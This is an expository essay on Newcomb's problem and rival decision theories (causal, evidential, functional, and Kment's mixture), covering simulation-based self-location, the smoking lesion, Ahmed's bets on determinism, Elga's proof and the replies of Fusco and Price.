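Neal thinks that CDT is right to take both boxes when no simulation is involved, and right to defect in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. He claims that one-boxing against a nearly perfect Predictor seems so attractive only when the Predictor must be simulating you. CDT also recommends one-boxing in those cases, so the attraction of one-boxing there is not evidence for EDT.

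Many one-boxers would say they take one box because they expect to get a million that way and only a thousand by taking both, not because they might be simulated. But this expectation is most compelling when the Predictor can foresee even your silliest and most arbitrary ways of choosing, which probably requires a very detailed simulation. So Neal could be right that the possibility of being simulated justifies taking one box, even if he is wrong that it motivates one-boxers.

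### Finding beliefs that make CDT choose well

Cooper and colleagues ask whether someone who follows CDT can always accept the *ex ante* optimal policy, given suitable initial beliefs about which version of themselves they are. They call a policy *ex ante* optimal if you would have wanted to commit to it beforehand, taking into account everything the policy indicates about the rest of the world. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to one-box.

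The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed earlier that when your choice is correlated only with those of exact copies, CDT combined with a general form of thirding always accepts the best policy. CDT accepts a policy if, when you expect every version of you to follow it, CDT gives you no reason to do anything else now.

Cooper and colleagues extend this to looser kinds of correlation. In their main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, Theodora, whom the authorities wake twice with no memory of the first time. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and nothing if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each waking with probability

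F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and then, with probability 5/6, did what the majority did, and otherwise did the opposite. Over two wakings there would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea can give herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated.

CDT permits the best policy, which is to cooperate about 88% of the time, for an expected payoff of 2.19. But it also permits always defecting, which is worth 2.08, and cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy available and is worth 1.68. So a CDT agent with the right beliefs can choose the best policy but isn't guaranteed to.

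It is also doubtful whether these are really beliefs about who you are. Theodora isn't running any simulations, and the number Dorothea imagines is partly arbitrary. In Newcomb's problem, adding a second simulation that the Predictor ignores would lower your chance of being real from 1/2 to 1/3. The advantage CDT assigns to one-boxing would fall from $499,500 to $333,000, but CDT would still recommend one-boxing.

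In another version of the example, Theodora's probability of cooperating involves a square root, which no fixed number of simulations can reproduce exactly. Cooper and colleagues handle this with a rule that weights each part of the world by how its behaviour responds to small changes in your policy. The rule works whenever this response has a derivative. One set of weights gives Dorothea a 5/6 chance of being Theodora, and CDT then permits the best policy, which in this version is always to cooperate.

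The approach can cover twins who know who they are, but only if each still gives some credence to being the other. Cooper and colleagues deliberately allow this, and mention twins whose shoes are different colours. This may be fine as a method of calculation, but as a belief it requires Dorothea to think she might be Theodora even though she can see that her shoes aren't the colour of Theodora's. The approach also assumes that she cares about Dorothea's payoff even if she turns out to be Theodora, so it doesn't cover the selfish simulation.

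The method also has mathematical limits. When a tiny change in your policy can abruptly change how the rest of the world behaves, there are problems in which no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy acceptable under CDT. Beliefs are reasonable, roughly, if they give some credence to being each exact copy of you that might exist and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

The other limit concerns randomness. Suppose you can pay $1 for one of two boxes or walk away. The Predictor has simulated you and put $3 in whichever box the simulation didn't choose. If the simulation walked away, the Predictor put the $3 in a random box. If you and the simulation can randomize independently, the best policy is to buy a box at random, for an average profit of 50 cents. This is also the only policy compatible with CDT with thirding.

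If you and the simulation share the same random numbers, you both always choose the same box, so any box you buy is empty and the best policy is to walk away. Suppose you expect both versions to do that. If you are real, each box has an even chance of holding $3, so CDT values buying one at 50 cents more than walking away. If you are simulated, your choice makes no difference, because the real you won't buy anything. CDT therefore recommends buying as long as you give yourself any chance of being real. Cooper and colleagues show that dropping the assumption that a CDT agent must expect to follow its own policy doesn't solve the problem. EDT avoids it, because you would learn from buying a box that the simulation had bought the same one and that you were about to lose your dollar.

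## Whether the correlation is a reason to act

A follower of CDT can accept every number in the calculation, including a Δ of 0.98, and still take both boxes, because they think you should judge an act by what it causes, not by what it reveals. Among people who take one box, some think any correlation is a reason to act, while others think it depends on where the correlation comes from.

### The smoking lesion

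The causal theorist's usual example is an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives them a fatal cancer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version with the dollar amounts from Newcomb's problem. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time.

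Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. On average, people then do as follows:

| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smokers** | $11,000 | $991,000 | $109,000 |
| **Non-smokers** | $10,000 | $990,000 | $892,000 |

Smokers are $1,000 better off in each group but much worse off overall, because most of them have the lesion. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. If you don't know which group you are in, EDT recommends not smoking, based on the overall figures in the last column. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking doesn't affect which group you are in and leaves you $1,000 better off in either one.

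Most people side with CDT in the smoking lesion case, which causal theorists point out has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. People with and without the lesion correspond to people whose opaque box is empty and people whose box is full, and within each group two-boxers are $1,000 better off. Causal theorists conclude that if it is silly to give up smoking for good news about a lesion, it should be equally silly to give up $1,000 for good news about a box.

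The tickle defence lets EDT escape the example if the lesion works through a craving that people can notice. In a version by Neal, everybody enjoys smoking equally, and the lesion instead makes people likely to adopt CDT and therefore to smoke, so there is no craving to notice. Somebody still deciding between the two theories should regard being persuaded by CDT as bad news about her health. Under EDT, that is a reason not to smoke, but it is hard to believe that resisting a philosophical argument would improve her health.

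Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers give up the original example, although their own theory handles it well. If everybody followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. So for the example to work, the agent has to live among people who decide differently from her, not realise that they do, and be unsure of her own desires.

### One forecast for everybody

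In Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem, the Predictor fills everybody's opaque box if one-boxing is popular and nobody's if it isn't. This illustrates the causal theorist's point without a lesion or hidden desires. In the earlier example, where Δ was 0.6, EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But whether the opaque boxes are full or empty, everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than everyone who takes only the opaque one.

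This removes one of the one-boxers' favourite arguments. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend one-boxing because it "has a better average return" than two-boxing. In the standard problem, a one-boxer can point to all the two-boxers who went home with $1,000, but in the impersonal problem she can't point to any two-boxer who did worse than she did.

She would have to look beyond a single town. Suppose the Predictor visits many towns of equal size, and the proportion of one-boxers is 0.8 in half of them and 0.2 in the rest. Over all the towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, just as EDT calculates. The causal theorist replies that this is like the smoking lesion problem, because one-boxers mostly live in the lucky towns but taking one box doesn't make a town lucky. Neal hopes that people who see this will also take both boxes in the standard problem.

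A follower of EDT can answer that you don't know which town you are in. Your neighbours who take both boxes will be $1,000 richer than those who take one, but you can't infer from this how much money to expect for yourself. Your own choice gives you some evidence about that. The reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already think such evidence should guide choice.

### Paying to know first

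The causal theorist has another argument, which goes back to Nozick. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment puts it in terms of a better-informed version of yourself. If you knew what was in the opaque box, you would take both boxes, whatever it was. The causal theorist concludes that you should take both now, since you already know what you would choose with more information.

You might also be able to buy the information. Ahmed has answered the philosopher John Pollock over an offer of this kind, in which $500 buys knowledge of the common cause in advance. In the impersonal problem, the common cause of your choice and the forecast is whatever makes one-boxing popular or unpopular in your town, so suppose you can pay $500 to learn the local proportion. You have three plans to consider:

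| Plan | If the boxes are full | If they are empty | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, then take both | $1,000,500 | $500 | $500,500 |
| Don't pay, take one | $1,000,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Don't pay, take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $201,000 |

These figures assume that paying is no evidence about the proportion. EDT prefers taking one box without learning the proportion, although paying and then taking both boxes would leave you $500 better off in either kind of town.

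In the standard problem, the evidential answer is easier to defend. A Predictor who is 99% accurate will usually foresee that you will buy the information and then take both boxes. People who buy it therefore average $10,500, while people who decline it and take one box average $990,000. On this view, the fee matters much less than the strong evidence of a low payout that buying the information gives you.

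You can't give that answer in the impersonal problem, where paying is neither good news nor bad. An EDT agent prefers ignorance there only because one-boxing in ignorance is good news, and learning the proportion removes the chance of that news. If you find this preference absurd, you have a reason to doubt EDT that doesn't assume CDT. But it doesn't follow that you should take both boxes when a Predictor has simulated you in particular.

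### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares would smoke and also take one box. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), you treat your decision procedure as a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Those results include the effects of anything else that computes the same function, such as a copy of you or a Predictor's model of you.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the Predictor and the participant to two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. If both are working out 6288 + 1048, and one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. The calculators don't influence each other, and they may have different designs, but what each displays depends on the same sum. Both calculators might also happen to be pink, but if somebody had bought a green one in Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the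 displays "subjunctively depend" on a common function, whereas the colours are merely correlated.

To evaluate an act under FDT, you take a model of the world with a variable for your function's output. You set this variable to the act, work out the consequences for everything that depends on the function, and leave everything else unchanged. Against a Predictor who models you with 99% accuracy, setting the output to "one box" makes it 99% likely that the million is there, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 1% likely. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as under EDT. But whether you have a lesion doesn't depend on your function's output, so the probability of a lesion is the same whichever output you suppose, and under FDT you should smoke.

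One argument for treating the two cases differently uses CDT's own standards. A follower of CDT would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, because this would cause the Predictor to fill the box. She would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because this would not affect whether she has the lesion. So even a follower of CDT should accept that a Predictor differs in some way from a lesion. Some causal theorists accept this difference and still recommend taking both boxes if you didn't bind yourself in time. They see no inconsistency, because by then you can't affect the prediction.

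By the same test, Neal's impersonal problem belongs with the lesion. If you bound yourself to take one box before the Predictor made its estimate, you would almost certainly not change the forecast, because you would be one person in a whole town. This weakens Neal's argument from the impersonal problem to the standard one. Someone can agree with him that it is right to take both boxes when one forecast covers everybody, and still think the case is different when the Predictor has a detailed model of you.

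FDT also differs from EDT when an agent knows its own procedure well. The earlier program with a 1% chance of a slip loses its evidential reason to one-box if it becomes almost certain that its procedure outputs "one box". Under FDT, the program would evaluate two-boxing by supposing that the procedure itself outputs "both boxes". The chance that the simulation one-boxes would then fall from 99% to 1%, however sure the program was of the procedure's real output.

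FDT does more than remove spurious correlations from EDT. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the Predictor has put the million in the second box only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. You see that they are full. EDT and CDT both recommend taking everything, since you know exactly what you will get, but FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. If the Predictor is 99% accurate and you would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty, Yudkowsky and Soares's method values a procedure that leaves the $1,000 at $990,010 and one that takes it at $11,000. These values average over everything that might have happened, including cases you can already see didn't happen.

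The theory also needs a way to suppose that a function has a different output, which for a deterministic function means supposing a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what depends on a function's output. Their formula takes a diagram of these dependencies as given, and they call finding the diagram perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

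### The same correlation from different sources

How much the missing diagram matters depends on what the Predictor is doing. Suppose the prizes are the usual ones and you know you are the real participant, so CDT can't recommend one-boxing on the grounds that you might be the simulation.

| Source of the prediction | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a deterministic agent | One box, since Δ = 1 | Both | One box |
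| Copy that makes its own random draws | One box if your uncertainty about the shared disposition makes Δ exceed 0.001 | Both | One box if your reasoning sets the odds for both of you; disputed if it doesn't |
| Partial model of a human | One box if Δ exceeds 0.001 | Both | Disputed: one box if the model counts as running your function well enough |
| Forecast from group membership | One box if your own Δ exceeds 0.001 | Both | Both if the link is merely statistical; disputed if the group reasons as you do |

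FDT and EDT agree when you face an exact copy of yourself, because you know that both instances compute the same function on the same input. The whiteboard twins should send each other the money under either theory.

A copy with its own random draws is more complicated. If your reasoning chooses the probability p of one-boxing, FDT recommends setting it to 1, as EDT does. But p might be a fact about your nerves that reasoning can't change. Then your function doesn't settle whether you one-box, and it isn't clear that the result of your private draw is an output of the function. If it isn't, your draw is only a symptom of p, much as smoking is a symptom of the lesion. EDT still treats the correlation as a reason to one-box as long as you don't know p.

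The hardest cases are those in which the Predictor's model of the agent is only partial. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if the model is imperfect or the agent is not deterministic, the dependence is weaker but still there. They don't say how crude a model can be before the dependence disappears. Suppose a Predictor retraces your reasoning 10% of the time and otherwise relies on your education and upbringing, so that Δ is 0.4 overall. The transparent box holds $200,000. EDT favours one box by 0.4 × $1,000,000 − $200,000 = $200,000. If only the retraced reasoning counts under FDT, the relevant difference is 0.1, and FDT favours both boxes by $200,000 − 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

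Somebody could object that a forecast from your upbringing is also a rough attempt to work out what your function will output. If so, the whole 0.4 may count, and FDT agrees with EDT. Followers of FDT could accept all the statistics and still disagree about this. With the usual prizes the disagreement would rarely matter, because a difference of 0.1 is a hundred times what is needed. It would matter if the forecast used only your group's record, because then perhaps none of the correlation comes from anything like your reasoning.

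### Bets on the past and on the laws

CDT has no such difficulty in Newcomb's problem, because it recommends taking both boxes in every row of the table. Ahmed has devised bets where the same consistency looks like a fault, and Kment discusses them in detail.

Suppose you are certain that the world is deterministic. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that you will keep your arm down. You can raise your arm or keep it down, with these results:

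| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise your arm** | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| **Keep it down** | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You can't affect yesterday or the laws, so you can't affect P. Raising your arm is $9 better in each column, so CDT recommends it. But if you raise your arm, P is false and you lose $1, whereas if you keep it down, P is true and you win $1. To win the $10, you would have to do something that the past and the laws have ruled out. Ahmed thinks you should keep your arm down, and Kment agrees.

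In another of Ahmed's cases, you have to say whether you believe a deterministic theory L, and you want to say something true. You are 95% confident in L, which is a law of nature if it is true. Surely you should affirm it. But CDT, in its best-known form, depends on what would have been true if you had acted differently. On the usual account, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, and then a small "miracle" would have broken the laws.

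Count a true statement as worth 1 and a false one as worth 0. Suppose L is true and you are going to affirm it. If you had denied it instead, there would have been a miracle, L would have been false, and your denial would have been true, so both statements are worth 1. If L is true and you are going to deny it, then by the same reasoning an affirmation would also have been false, so both are worth 0. So if L is true, CDT values both statements equally, at your probability of affirming L. If L is false, affirming it is worth 0 and denying it is worth 1. Suppose you are 95% confident that L is true, and you consider yourself equally likely to affirm or deny it whether or not it is true. Then affirming is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and denying is worth 0.475 + 0.05 = 0.525, so CDT recommends denying L even though you are nearly sure it is true.

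A causal theorist could say that the distant past would have been slightly different, and that no miracle would have occurred. That gives the right answer about L, but Kment shows that the same problem arises with a modified bet on the past.

James Joyce defends CDT by arguing that if your act is already determined, you don't really have a decision to make, so you should evaluate your options on the assumption that it isn't determined. Kment replies with another bet. Betting on determinism wins you $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses you $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins you $1 if it is false. If you ignored the possibility of determinism because it would leave you with no real decision, you would bet against it to win $1, even though you are highly confident that it is true.

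### Kment's mixture of the two theories

Kment proposes evaluating an act by asking how good the outcome would be if you performed it, holding fixed every fact your decision can't affect, including the past and the laws of nature. CDT goes wrong in Ahmed's bets because it evaluates an act by imagining that some of these facts are different.

If determinism is true, however, the facts you can't affect are compatible with only one act. You can't perform any other act while all these facts stay fixed, so the question has no answer for those acts. Kment therefore evaluates each act on the assumption that these facts leave it possible. If you are certain that they determine your choice, assuming that one-boxing is possible amounts to assuming that you will one-box, which is how EDT evaluates one-boxing. If you are certain that they leave both acts open, the assumption adds no information, and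 the result is the same as under CDT.

In general, the value of an act is a mixture:

value = w × (EDT's value, if the act is determined) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value, if it is not)

Here w is your credence that facts beyond your influence settle whether you perform the act, *given that those facts leave the act possible*. This isn't the same as your credence in determinism.

Suppose the Predictor is 99% accurate and you think you are equally likely to take one box or both. Let d be your credence that your choice is determined, and suppose that neither your choice nor the Predictor's accuracy is evidence about this. If d is 0.5, there is a 25% chance that you are determined to take one box, a 25% chance that you are determined to take both, and a 50% chance that your choice is not determined. To evaluate one-boxing, you exclude the case in which you are determined to take both, because one-boxing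 is impossible there. The remaining cases have probabilities of 25% and 50%, so w is 25/75, or 1/3. The calculation for two-boxing gives the same w.

Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Under CDT, they are worth $500,000 and $501,000. So on Kment's view, one-boxing is worth

1/3 × $990,000 + 2/3 × $500,000 = $663,333

and two-boxing is worth

1/3 × $11,000 + 2/3 × $501,000 = $337,667

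| d | w | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | $525,789 | $475,211 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | $663,333 | $337,667 |
| 0.9 | 0.818 | $900,909 | $100,091 |
| 1 | 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

In this example, the advantage of one-boxing is w × M × Δ − K, which is EDT's usual formula with the correlation multiplied by w. With the usual prizes, you should take one box if you think there is more than about a 0.2% chance that your choice is determined. Few people could honestly put the chance lower. If the transparent box held $500,000, the threshold would be about 68%.

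So far, determinism has mattered only because it can affect Δ. On Kment's view it matters directly, even when Δ stays the same. Suppose you are certain that the past makes one of your options 99.99% likely but doesn't determine which you take. Two-boxing is then worth $501,000 to you and one-boxing $500,000, so you should take both boxes. If you instead become certain that the past fully determines your choice, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, even though the Predictor is still 99% accurate and Δ is still 0.98.

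The jump looks implausible, and Kment considers this objection. He replies that the jump follows from evaluating each act on the assumption that it is possible. This assumption gives you excellent evidence about the box if the past leaves only one act open, but no evidence if the past leaves both open, even barely. That explains the jump, but not everyone will find it easier to accept. A fluctuation with a one in ten thousand chance of changing your mind hardly affects the correlation, so it seems a poor reason to stop caring about it.

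If you are certain that your choices are determined, Kment's theory gives the same advice as EDT in every case, however the correlation arises. On this theory, you should therefore refrain from smoking in the lesion case, unless you already know enough about yourself that your choice gives you no further evidence about whether you have the lesion. You should also take one box in the impersonal problem. FDT makes almost the opposite distinction, since its advice depends on where a correlation comes from and doesn't require determinism.

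The mixture also doesn't always lie between EDT and CDT in an obvious way. Kment imagines three blackboards, exactly one of which is correct. There is a 60% chance that L is true and determines that you will deny it, a 10% chance that L is true and determines that you will affirm it, and a 30% chance that L is false and your choice is partly random. L is therefore 70% likely, and in Kment's example it stays 70% likely whichever statement you make, so EDT recommends affirming it. On Kment's view, you evaluate affirming L by setting aside the 60% case, in which you can't affirm it. That leaves 10% against 30%, so an affirmation has a 25% chance of being true. You evaluate denying L by setting aside the 10% case, so a denial has a 30/90, or 33%, chance of being true. Kment's view therefore implies that you should deny L even though it is probably true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection,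 though it is the sort of result that Ahmed used against CDT.

### Elga's proof and Fusco's reply

Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, discusses a proof by the philosopher Adam Elga that seems to show that no revised version of CDT could get Ahmed's bets right and still take both boxes.

Let D be a deterministic theory that you are confident is true. Let H be a detailed description of the distant past which, if D is true, holds exactly when you are going to raise your hand. You consider two offers:

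- Raise your hand to win a prize if D is true, or keep it down to win the same prize if D is false.
- You get $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever you do. If you keep your hand down, you also get $1,000.

It seems right to raise your hand for the first, since you are confident of D. The second is a Newcomb problem, so a causal theorist will keep her hand down.

Most decision theories evaluate an act by supposing that you perform it and working out how likely the various outcomes would then be. They disagree only about how to do the supposing. Write R for the probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and N for those on the supposition that you don't. Preferring to raise your hand for the bet on D requires

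R(D) > N(not D)

Preferring to keep it down in the Newcomb problem, however small the extra prize, requires

R(H) ≤ N(H)

If you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true as well, so R(H) is at least R(D). If you keep it down and H is true, D must be false, so N(H) is at most N(not D). Put these together:

R(D) ≤ R(H) ≤ N(H) ≤ N(not D) < R(D)

No way of supposing can yield both verdicts, because that would require a number to be less than itself. EDT does not yield the Newcomb verdict. Neither does Kment's theory, if you are confident enough of D and the theory recommends betting on D at all.

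Fusco replies that the proof uses the same probabilities for both offers, whereas your probabilities may change as you deliberate. An offer can make you more likely to do something. If you think D predicts what you do, your being more likely to do it is also evidence about the distant past. So you can start with one set of beliefs and, after receiving either offer, have different beliefs by the time you act.

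In Fusco's example, you live in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she predicted you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted you would go. You begin 75% sure you will stay. Under CDT, staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. As you lean further towards staying, it looks even better, so you settle on it.

Suppose instead that a different predictor put $20 in your bank account if she predicted that you would stay, and that $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. This is a Newcomb problem. CDT recommends taking the bus, and as you ride, you become more and more sure that your account is empty. You started with the same beliefs in both cases, but CDT recommended staying in one and going in the other. In Fusco's view, CDT can also recommend different choices for Elga's two offers.

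What if both offers arrive at once? You can't then finish deliberating with two sets of beliefs. Fusco answers that this would be a single new decision, with the prizes added together. In the New Jersey example, you would get $30 for staying if the predictors expected you to stay, and nothing if they didn't. For going, you would get $25 or $20. Neither choice is better in both cases, so this is no longer a Newcomb problem, and CDT can recommend either without betraying its principles. (With your initial beliefs, going is worth $23.75 and staying $22.50.)

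This blocks the proof if you accept that a prize can change what you ought to believe about the distant past. Fusco regards that as a modest exception to the usual separation between what we want and what we believe. But the recommended choice may depend on which way you were leaning to begin with. In the simple Hoboken case, settling on staying gets you $10, although you could have ended up equally sure of getting $15 in Secaucus. Fusco therefore prefers a more permissive version of CDT, which allows any choice that looks best once you are certain you will make it.

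She also responds to Joyce's worry that a determined act involves no decision. Even if one of your options is impossible, you can choose which one you will come to believe is impossible.

### Price on chance

Price raises the problem without assuming determinism. Lewis, the best-known defender of two-boxing, also held that if you know the chance of an event, your credence in it should usually equal that chance. He allowed an exception for what he called inadmissible evidence, such as a reliable prophecy about how a fair coin will land. If you have such a prophecy, you should believe it and ignore the coin's fairness.

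Suppose a prophecy links the coin to your own choice. A bet on heads wins $100 if the coin lands heads and loses $150 if it lands tails. The coin is fair and you can't influence it, but an infallible source tells you that it lands heads for 99% of people who take the bet and 1% of those who decline. If you use the coin's 50% chance of heads, the bet loses $25 on average. If you use the prophecy instead, as Lewis's exception seems to allow, you should expect to win $97.50 on average by taking the bet.

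Price argues that cases like this are Newcomb problems, and that they put Lewis's two views in conflict. Lewis's rule about evidence seems to recommend taking the bet, while his CDT recommends declining it if you are undecided, because you still think heads and tails are equally likely.

A causal theorist might say that such a reliable link would make you doubt that the bet has no effect on the coin. Price's own solution is similar. He suggests that causal and evidential decision theory are related in the same way as chance and credence, as the objective and subjective sides of one practical matter. If a correlation still holds given everything you know while you are deliberating, you may be entitled to treat it like a causal connection. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the process behind the correlation is deterministic or random, because even a fair coin can be evidence of what you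 did.
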